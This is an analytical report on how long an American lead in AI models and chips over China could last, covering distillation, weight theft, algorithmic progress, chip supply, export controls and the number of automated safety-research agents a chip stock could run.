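Distillation also can't replace training by trial and error, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. To get a model that reasons well in many settings, followers have to build the practice tasks and run this training themselves. Anthropic adds that distilling effectively takes a minimum amount of compute, so a chip shortage would weaken distillation too.

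### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic has since said that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions and systematically collect Claude's answers. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it takes to distill R1. The Korea Times reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in September.

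Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. After Moonshot released K3, the head of the White House's science and technology office accused the company of distilling it from Fable 5. The blogger ignacyr writes in *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper* that the official offered no public proof. Moonshot, which has given the most specific reply of these developers, answered that Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, too short a time to train such a model.

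That answer is good for K3's main training run, since nobody trains a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in five weeks. It is weaker for the final stages of training, where a few billion tokens can make a difference, and it doesn't rule out the use of older Claude models.

The timing of Chinese progress doesn't settle whether distillation caused it. scaling01 found that since the autumn of 2025, Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American developers' scores. Distillation could explain this, but catching up is generally easier than leading, and developers may have trained for the tests in the index. scaling01 also chose the two Chinese developers that improved fastest for the comparison.

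### Published weights and stolen weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives everyone the finished model at once. Users can run it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The Decoder reports that Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight model. The leading developers keep their best models closed, so nobody gets those models this way.

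Users of published weights also need chips to run them. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Developers could also stop publishing weights. Epoch AI notes that Meta has moved away from open release and that Alibaba shows signs of doing so, although Baidu has gone the other way. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, companies and countries that rely on those models would fall further behind, even if the Chinese developers did not.

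Theft could give a rival the leader's best model, including one that the leader has not released. Heim points out in ChinaTalk that a training run may need tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. A thief who gets the file can skip the training run. The thief can also distill from the model in the strict sense, because they can see its output probabilities, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account.

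Stealing a model file does not relieve the thief's shortage of chips, which are needed both to run copies of the model and to develop a successor. The file also lacks the training data, the code and the record of failed experiments, which would all help in making the next model.

Suppose a country normally trails by seven months and steals a model on the day the leader finishes it. Its lag falls to zero, then grows by a month every month. After seven months its own developers would have reached that level anyway, so a single theft saves at most seven months, plus any time the country gains by using the stolen model to speed up its research. A country with lasting access to the leader's servers would gain much more, because it could take every new model as it appeared. Its models would match the leader's for as long as the access lasted, and the leader's remaining advantage would be its chips.

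### How fast the cost of catching up falls

A follower with few chips can wait until an old capability takes little enough compute to reproduce. Estimates of how fast this happens differ enormously, though *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three that nearly agree. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses a factor of four a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate about three from a study of prices.

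*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher estimates. For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median result is that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold each year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. The paper's final estimate is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

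As a check, the study compares two Alibaba models. The newer one came seven and a half months later and outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it cost more to run. Higher inference costs would have offset some of Alibaba's training savings, so a company that catches up with little training compute can still need plenty of serving capacity.

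These estimates partly measure different things. The lower ones try to isolate improvements in methods. MIRI's includes everything that helps a latecomer, such as distillation and the example set by the first developer, so it is the better measure for a question about diffusion. But it also includes tuning to popular tests, which makes the fall look faster than it is, and it is very unstable, with results for single levels ranging from about 2-fold a year to nearly 30,000-fold. Some of the lower estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that different assumptions could change them by close to a factor of ten.

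The lag formula can take these estimates into account. If the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, then

lag in years = log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly fall in compute needed).

The table uses a tenfold gap in compute and fourfold yearly growth on both sides.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Lag |
|---|---|
| None | 20 months |
| 3-fold | 11 months |
| 16-fold | 7 months |
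| 60-fold | 5 months |

The measured lags of four to eight months fit the higher estimates if the gap in compute is tenfold. But if a leading American developer has only three times the compute of the best-equipped Chinese one, even a threefold yearly fall gives a lag of about five months. So the lags can't show which estimate is right without better figures for individual Chinese developers' chips.

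The same formula shows how much distillation could matter. Suppose a leader has 16 times a follower's compute, both increase their compute fourfold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year. The lead is then about 13 months. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by another factor of four, which is within Epoch AI's "several-fold", the effective ratio drops from 16 to 4 and the lead halves.

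On the same assumptions, if distillation stopped completely but methods kept spreading, the elevenfold American advantage Anthropic cites would give a lead of about 12 months, only the low end of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

### Whether holding models back slows rivals

Competitors can't distill a model until they have access to it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview three and a half months before Fable 5 went on sale, so a competitor waiting for public access to a model of that class would have been delayed by at least that long. It also couldn't have used the model for its own research during that time, and Anthropic names such use as another way Chinese developers benefit from American AI.

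Developers can also reveal less of the models they sell. Many now hide the full text of a model's reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with such measures. Chinese models fell behind on the Artificial Analysis index that autumn. But the American government was restricting chip rentals in the same months, and Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, so it is hard to say how much the defences contributed.

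Restricting a model's release does little to stop the other ways that models and know-how reach competitors. When Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, every competitor learned that such a model was possible. Employees can still take what they know to a competitor, and thieves can steal a model that isn't on sale. The developer also loses revenue by holding a model back.

A compromise is to sell a weaker version of the model. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model Anthropic distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, Anthropic still earns money from Fable 5, but competitors who distill it are learning from a less capable model than Mythos Preview.

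## How long a lead in chips and data centers lasts

A leader with more chips keeps that advantage after its models and methods have spread, but rivals add more chips every month. How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast each side buys chips and whether either could lose its supply.

### Who has the chips

About 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate draws on customs records and domestic production, so it includes chips that China makes for itself. The American share has been rising, from 60 to 63% of new computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less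 than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip it received was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

That makes the American lead about seven to one. An earlier count in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States 75% and China 15%, or five to one, but it covered only known large computing systems. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used similar data, treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because China reveals little about its data centers. Customs records avoid that problem, but they can miss smuggled chips.

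Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI studied in November 2026 has 7% of that, or roughly 100,000.

Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list because they rent nearly all the chips they use.

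### Why a stock has to be renewed

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Had it added nothing after 2023, it would have finished 2025 with 6% of the compute it actually had. OpenAI added more than three quarters of its 2025 total in that year alone, which suggests that a lead in chips depends mostly on recent purchases.

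The purchases keep getting bigger. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than all the computing power OpenAI had nine months earlier, although data centers may need time to install and switch on the chips.

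Suppose a leader has R times as many chips as a rival and stops buying, while the rival's stock grows by a factor g every year. The rival draws level after t years, when gᵗ = R, so

t = ln R ÷ ln g.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's AI chips could do 2.6 times as much arithmetic in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and could run 4.6 times as many AI agents. Chinese companies' stock of AI chips has grown more slowly. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cites Epoch AI's estimate that it rose from 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, growing about 2.2 times a year. The table shows how many years a lead would last at each rate.

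| Lead when the leader stops buying | Rival grows 2.2-fold a year | 2.6-fold | 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 1 (OpenAI over Anthropic in 2025, by OpenAI's figures) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 7 to 1 (United States over China) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 to 1 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

By the lag formula, a leader with ten times as many chips as its rival stays 2.4 years ahead in compute while both stocks grow 2.6-fold a year. If the leader stops buying chips and the rival's stock keeps growing at that rate, the rival catches up in 2.4 years.

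Leaders rarely stop expanding completely. If the leader starts with R times the rival's stock and grows by a factor h each year, while the rival grows by a larger factor g, the lead lasts ln R ÷ ln(g ÷ h) years. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports forecasts that five American companies would spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major players. He gives growth rates of about 76% for the Americans and over 80% for the Chinese. At 76% and 80%, Chinese spending would take about 90 years to catch up. Nobody can forecast spending that far ahead, and the two growth rates may come from different analyses, but the calculation shows that a rival growing only slightly faster than the leader closes the gap very slowly.

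The survival formula probably overstates how long a leader that stops buying chips would keep its lead, because suppliers would sell its rivals some of the chips it would have bought. The effect would be strongest between companies in the same country. Export controls would keep many of those chips out of China.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster than arithmetic

An AI agent working on a long job repeatedly refers to a record of what it has already done. The chip has to keep that record in fast memory, and each new step adds only a little text. Epoch AI's measure of agent capacity reflects this. It estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian account of Li's study. The result depends on the size and speed of the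 memory and the connections between chips, as well as on arithmetic speed. Nvidia's GB300 chip has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200.

Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, had only half of the world's peak arithmetic in mid-2026 but about 73% of its agent capacity, leaving 27% for all other chips. If China had no Blackwell chips and its chips were typical of the rest, its 10% of the arithmetic would give it only about 5% of the agent capacity. The American lead in running agents is therefore probably larger than seven to one. The 4.6-fold column in the table fits a rival that can buy the newest chips, such as another American company, much better than it fits China.

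The agent figures come from a hardware model that leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI checked the model against Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. Growth is also likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation to improve on the GB300 about 2.2-fold per chip. If growth settled at 3.3-fold a year, a tenfold lead would last 1.9 years after the leader stopped buying.

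Second Thoughts gives a broader reason to expect a slowdown. Before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs without building a new industry. That existing capacity will eventually run out. The essay says AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, which looks too high. Epoch AI's data show 3.3-fold growth a year, which would give a total of about 200-fold. Whichever figure is right, slower growth would make a lead in existing chips last longer, because a rival would need more time to build a larger stock.

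### What an old chip is worth

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation. At that rate, a rival that spends the same amount three years after the leader gets 3.3 times the compute. But performance per dollar improves unevenly. It hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, so a leader that buys just before a new generation arrives sees its lead shrink especially fast. By January 2026, the H100 accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

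Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. OpenAI's data center power grew about tenfold in 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew 17-fold. A data center owner that can't get a bigger power connection may therefore want to replace chips that still work.

The chip analyst Dylan Patel argues, on the other hand, that scarcity has raised the value of older chips. Customers who can't get the newest chips bid for old ones, and an hour on an old chip is worth more if it can run a better model. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI models to process text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process it. Anthropic's decision to lease all of Colossus 1, despite its awkward mixture of chips, fits this explanation.

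Patel's argument is about price, and a higher price doesn't make a chip faster. If a leader stopped buying during a shortage and its rivals could still get chips, its share of the world's compute would shrink just as quickly as it would without a shortage. Scarcity can make it easier to keep buying, because high rents from old chips can help pay for new ones, but those rents could fall quickly once supply catches up with demand.

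### Chinese chips and the memory they need

China could end the American lead by making enough chips of its own, but its largest AI chipmaker, Huawei, is falling further behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's output could still grow even as it falls relative to Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output rose 2.5-fold a year, the pace of the whole market, a drop from 4% to 1% would mean that Huawei's output grew by about 60% over the two years.

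This memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) treat HBM as the main limit on AI chip production everywhere and use forecasts of HBM shipments to estimate how many chips the world can make. Inc. Russia reports that Micron, an American memory maker, expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028. American and allied buyers can at least compete for the available supply.

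The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Huawei stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and unfinished processors before export controls took effect. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also helped make more than three million advanced processors for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in breach of American rules. Recent Chinese production may therefore be higher than the country's factories can sustain once those stocks run out.

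A shortage of memory also hurts China when it uses its chips. The long conversations typical of agents put particular strain on HBM, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, because the chip has to store so much earlier text. Inc. Russia reports that agents now process about five times as many tokens as people do on the OpenRouter marketplace, and that more than 85% of the agents' tokens are text the model has already seen. If agents become the main use of AI, H100-equivalents will overstate the strength of a country with plenty of arithmetic capacity but little fast memory.

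Other figures make China look more successful. Chip Briefing cites Morgan Stanley data showing that China's dependence on foreign AI chips fell from 90% in 2021 to less than 60% in 2025, and that new designs could help reduce it to 25% over about five years. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips, but considers the companies five to ten years behind Nvidia and AMD in data center chips.

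Lower dependence on foreign computing power makes China harder to cut off, but it doesn't show that China is catching up. Suppose a country gets 60 units of computing power from abroad and 40 from its own factories. If export controls cut the foreign supply to 20, its dependence drops from 60% to 33%, and its total supply drops by 40%.

### Export rules, smuggling and chips abroad

A change in American policy could raise China's chip supply much faster than new factories could. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies had to wait several months to order any, and could then do so only for specific institutions and uses.

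The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so a million of them would nearly double the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. For running agents, they would be worth only about 125,000 GB300s on Epoch AI's measure. Selling China older chips would therefore help it train models more than it would help it run agents. Selling it Blackwell chips would help with both, and a US president could permit those sales with a single decision.

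Smuggling has already narrowed the American lead considerably. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI's yearly shares imply that about 10 million of them were in the United States. Chinese companies had 1.16 million, not counting smuggled chips, which made the American lead almost nine to one. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median cuts the American lead to about 5.5 to one, and adding the highest estimate cuts it to less than four to one. If American buying stopped and China's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the median amount would let China catch up about half a year sooner.

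China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the difference as a possible sign of chip smuggling. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain by routine error.

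Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI excludes these rentals from its smuggling estimate, and noted in April 2026 that American rules generally permitted them, except for certain customers and uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them. One author added up every way China could have got chips, and another worked backwards from what Chinese models would need for training and for serving users. Both reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Despite this agreement, the report claims only to be accurate within a factor of ten, mainly because smuggling and remote use are hard to see. It calls for cloud companies to check who their customers are, which would also make American policy easier to judge.

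Rented chips are the part of China's supply that the United States could most easily remove, because a provider can cut off a customer in a day, while nobody can recall servers already in China. The American government made foreign rentals harder during 2026. According to Heffernan, critics have accused Moonshot of training partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand, and China's embassy has called the accusations entirely unfounded. If they were true, Kimi K3 would be weaker evidence of how far China can get with the chips inside its borders.

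### Electricity

China has far more new electricity than its AI chips need. It has added 1,100 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2022, including 420 in 2025, according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* Much of this is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their capacity. Even so, the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 needed only a little over 10 gigawatts, about 2.5% of the capacity China added in 2025.

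American electricity supply is tighter. Aberdeen Investments cites estimates that data centers used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, over 4% of national consumption, and could use more than 600 by 2030. The increase equals about 48 gigawatts running day and night. Electricity prices rose 6.3% in the year to January 2026, and more than half of Americans surveyed blamed data centers for higher bills.

The price of electricity is unlikely to stop American developers. Servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and electricity is only part of the rest. The greater danger is a long wait for enough power, or local opposition that stops construction, because chips add nothing to a country's computing capacity until they are installed and powered.

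If power shortages held American growth to twofold a year while China managed 2.6-fold, a sevenfold American lead would last about seven years. A power shortage would therefore have to be severe and long to end the lead, and China would also need enough chips to use its advantage in electricity. Abundant power lets China make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, but only as many as it can make or import.

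American companies could build data centers abroad where power is easier to get, though this brings other risks. Epoch AI expects that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which the war in Iran has made more likely, could slow data center expansion and disrupt investment from the Gulf, but probably wouldn't derail the global build-out.

### Taiwan

Almost all AI computing power comes from TSMC's factories in Taiwan (Stanford HAI, 2026). TSMC plans large investments in American factories, but it will take several years for much production to move, according to Tom's Hardware's *US trade deficit hits a record $1.2 trillion*. In 2025 the US imported more than $450 billion of computer hardware and semiconductors.

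A blockade or war could stop that supply, but would not necessarily end the American lead. If nobody could get new chips, the United States would keep its sevenfold advantage for as long as its existing chips worked. The lead would be in danger if Chinese factories kept producing and American buyers had no replacement for TSMC. Even then, if China increased its stock by half every year on its own, it would need almost five years to close a sevenfold gap.

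Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Epoch traced chips through the industries that buy and use them, so the estimate covers each economy as a whole, not AI developers specifically. A long disruption could slow AI development everywhere, which would make a lead in existing chips more valuable.

China has some power over American chip production in return. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, writes that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, and that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Even a small share of supplies can matter, because a factory can stop for lack of a single material.

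### A country's lead and a company's

An American AI developer doesn't automatically benefit from its country's lead in chips. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute can use their chips for their own products and models, or rent them to whichever developer pays most.

A cloud provider could erase one AI developer's lead over another by moving rented chips between them. Suppose one developer rents 1.4 million H100-equivalents and another rents 1 million. If a provider moves 200,000 from the first to the second, each has 1.2 million, although the leader has lost only a seventh of its chips. A country's seven-to-one lead could not be erased so easily.

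Contracts delay such a shift only until they end. Once the initial terms are over, SpaceX will have to give Anthropic only 90 days' notice before ending service. A large data center takes much longer than that to build, so Anthropic would have to find another provider with spare chips. Its longer contracts with Amazon and Google give it more security.

The 2026 shortage affected companies that owned chips as well as those that rented them. Even Google rented extra chips from SpaceX, and Anthropic could not meet all the demand from its paying customers. In a shortage, a developer that already controls chips has an advantage that a richer rival can't immediately buy.

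Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, since OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled. That would bring the national lead and the companies' leads closer together, but growth at that pace depends on suppliers keeping up. Such growth would also make a pause riskier, because if a company slowed down for safety and gave up its place in the suppliers' queue, a competitor might take it.

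## How many automated safety researchers a stock of chips can run

A developer with a lead in chips could use some of them to make its systems safer while the lead lasts. It would run copies of its best model as automated safety researchers, which are AI agents that study how to make AI systems safe and need little human help. By Heim's argument about AI workers, a developer with ten times the chips would have ten times the safety researchers. The number it could run depends on how much computation each agent needs and how many chips the developer can spare.

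### From a training run to a workforce

A developer that can afford to train a model can afford to run a great many copies of it, as Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, showed with a short calculation. A model with N parameters (the numbers in its weights) needs about 2N operations to generate one token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, since the chips also have to work out how to adjust every parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. If the same chips then generate text for as long as the training took, they produce

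6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens over 90 days. The same chips can generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. That is enough to run about 116,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. According to Epoch AI, a person thinks at about 380 words a minute. That is roughly 8 tokens a second, so each copy would produce text about six times as fast as a person thinks.

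The model's size cancels out of the formula, but larger models normally train on more text. At the 20 tokens of text per parameter that Finnveden assumes, a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the text and a hundred times the compute to train. To finish training in the same 90 days, the developer needs a hundred times as many chips. Each copy needs only ten times as much compute to run, so those chips can run ten times as many copies.

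### What lowers the count

Chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train models. During training they can process a whole passage at once, because every word already exists. During generation they must finish each token before starting the next, and they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assumes that chips reach about 40% of their peak speed in training, while Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30% for generation. At 10%, the 116,000 copies fall to 29,000, and at 5% to about 14,000. Developers can recover some of this loss by running the finished model with less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

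Long contexts reduce the count further, because each copy needs memory for what it has already read and written. Dean gives the example of a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, and about 11 are left for the copies' contexts. He estimates that this is enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens each. If each copy had 262,000 tokens in memory, the length Epoch AI uses to measure capacity for agents, the chip would hold only about 34 copies.

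Faster copies also use more chip time per token. In Dean's example, a thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies would be 30 times as fast, but together they would produce a fifteenth as much text. A developer in a hurry might accept the lower total output for research in which each step depends on the one before.

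Many leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of parameters used per token, in both training and generation, so the result of 3D tokens still holds. But the chips have to keep all the parameters in memory, which takes 35 H100s for Kimi K3.

Finally, one copy doesn't do the same amount of work as one person. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens, including its reasoning, for a programming task that takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, that takes between 33 minutes and five and a half hours. But a copy can run 24 hours a day, so it would do the daily work of between half a person and five people working eight hours each. The 29,000 copies would match between 16,000 and 160,000 people, but only on tasks the model can do.

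A commenter on *Before smart AI* pointed out that reasoning models can use extra computation to produce better answers as well as more answers. A developer might therefore run fewer researchers and have each think for longer. Finnveden replied that a model producing many mediocre thoughts could look to a user like a single very clever AI, so the two choices may differ less than they seem.

### Three published estimates

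In 2023, Finnveden imagined someone training a model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips, which was then equivalent to about 1 million H100s. Assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed in both training and generation, he found that they could afterwards generate 23 million tokens a second, enough for about 500,000 streams of text at 50 tokens a second. He cautioned that many of the world's chips at the time had too little memory to run such a model efficiently.

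Finnveden then asked how much safety research a cautious coalition could do if it stopped advancing its models when they became dangerous and used all of this capacity for safety. He assumed that 100 tokens are equivalent to one second of a human researcher's work, and that the model could produce them as ten parallel streams of ten tokens. Each AI researcher would then work at five times human speed, for 24 hours a day instead of eight, and do 15 months of work in a month. He concluded that each month of lead would give the coalition the work of 15,000 researchers for 15 months.

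His assumptions actually give about 46,000 researchers. He counted the longer working day when he calculated how fast each researcher would work, but not when he calculated the total amount of work. This threefold error matters less than the assumption of 100 tokens per second of human work, which Finnveden says he more or less made up. That figure falls within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, which works out at 28 to 278 tokens per second, though the range is for programming tasks, not research.

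Dean's estimate is part of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In his summary, the leading company ends 2027 with about 1 million copies of a superhuman AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, and needs 6% of its compute to run them. His detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, about two fifths of the total output in the summary.

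Dean gets these large numbers by assuming that the company has 15 million H100-equivalents, builds special chips with very fast memory, and shrinks its best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while making it much more capable. His compute forecast has been fairly accurate so far. He expected the leading company to average 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply an average of about 900,000. The rest of his forecast depends on AI research speeding up as much as it does in the scenario.

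Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with the chips it already had. It estimated that OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 44% of its stock, to run models. It calculated how many tokens those chips would produce, checked the result against ChatGPT's traffic, and settled on about 19 trillion a day. If a token from GPT-5 were worth as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI would have had 80 million workers. Based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for programming tasks, Epoch AI got 2.4 to 24 million. Its combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

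The table shows the three estimates on the same scale, using Finnveden's figure of 100 tokens per second of human work and an eight-hour working day.

| | Finnveden | Dean, end of 2027 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running the model (H100-equivalents) | 1 million | 1 million | 480,000 |
| Parameters used per token | 11 trillion | 2 trillion | 50 to 300 billion |
| Tokens per second | 23 million | 258 million | 220 million |
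| Tokens per second per H100-equivalent | 23 | 258 | 458 |
| Equivalent human workers | 0.7 million | 7.7 million | 6.6 million |

Most of the difference comes from the size of the model. Finnveden expected capable models to be enormous, whereas GPT-5 probably has a small fraction of the parameters he assumed. Dean and Epoch AI reach nearly the same number of workers by coincidence, since Dean assumes twice as many chips running a much larger model. None of the three estimates shows that the workers could do safety research. Epoch AI says its 7 million workers could not replace 7 million employees, because there are many tasks the models can't do at all.

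Another method is to divide the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. With Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, this gives only about 100,000 workers. Nobody knows the brain's computing power with any precision, so this estimate is less reliable than one based on the number of tokens a model uses to finish a task.

### The agents at work in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The agents worked on all kinds of AI research, so only some of them were doing safety research. Few if any were fully automated researchers, since Anthropic reported that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured.

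Anthropic could probably run far more than 30,000 agents. At Epoch AI's 2025 rate for GPT-5, 30,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second continuously would need only about 3,300 H100-equivalents. A larger model with long contexts might need ten times as many, but even 33,000 would be 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The number of agents at Anthropic is therefore a poor measure of how many its chips could run. It more likely depends on how much useful work the staff can find for agents and how many experiments the company can afford.

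The cost of one safety project supports this. In April 2026 Anthropic described how nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is about $22 an hour for each agent. An agent writing 50 tokens a second at GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens would cost $1.80 an hour. Claude may cost more per token, and agents also read long records of earlier work, but much of the difference probably paid for experiments.

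At $22.50 an hour each, 116,000 agents working around the clock would cost about $5.7 billion a quarter, more than half of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic might pay less than this for its own agents, but they could still take up a large part of its compute budget, even if they look almost free when one counts only tokens.

Outsiders can't yet check how much the agents contribute. METR had unusually good access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk.

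### Ten times the chips, or a model that needs a tenth as many

Suppose two developers have the same model, but one has 1 million H100-equivalents and the other has 100,000. Each gives a tenth of its chips to safety research, using half of those to run agents and half to run the agents' experiments. If we assume for simplicity that each agent needs one H100-equivalent, the first developer has 50,000 automated safety researchers and the second has 5,000.

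Now suppose the poorer developer has a model that does the same work with a tenth of the compute. It can then also run 50,000 agents, matching the richer developer. But experiments still take as much compute as before, so each of its agents has only a tenth as much compute for testing ideas as each of the richer developer's. To give its agents the same amount, the poorer developer needs 0.1 H100-equivalents to run each agent and 1 for that agent's experiments, so its 10,000 chips are enough for about 9,100 agents.

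| Developer and model | Chips for safety | Agents | Chips for experiments, per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Poorer, same model | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Poorer, efficient model, half its chips on experiments | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.1 |
| Poorer, efficient model, same experiments per agent | 10,000 | 9,100 | 1 |

In the last case the richer developer still has 5.5 times as many researchers. Its advantage would be larger if experiments took most of the compute. Dean expects experiments to use about six times as many chips as the agents do by the end of 2027. At that ratio, a tenfold gain in the model's efficiency would cut the richer developer's lead only from 10 times as many researchers to about 8.7 times. The gain would narrow the lead more if the experiments consisted mostly of running the efficient model, as they might in a study of how it behaves.

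A tenfold gain in efficiency is plausible. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 11 months, though cheaper chips account for part of it, so the compute needed falls more slowly. But the poorer developer benefits only while the richer one lacks an equally efficient model. Once both have one, the richer developer can again run ten times as many agents.

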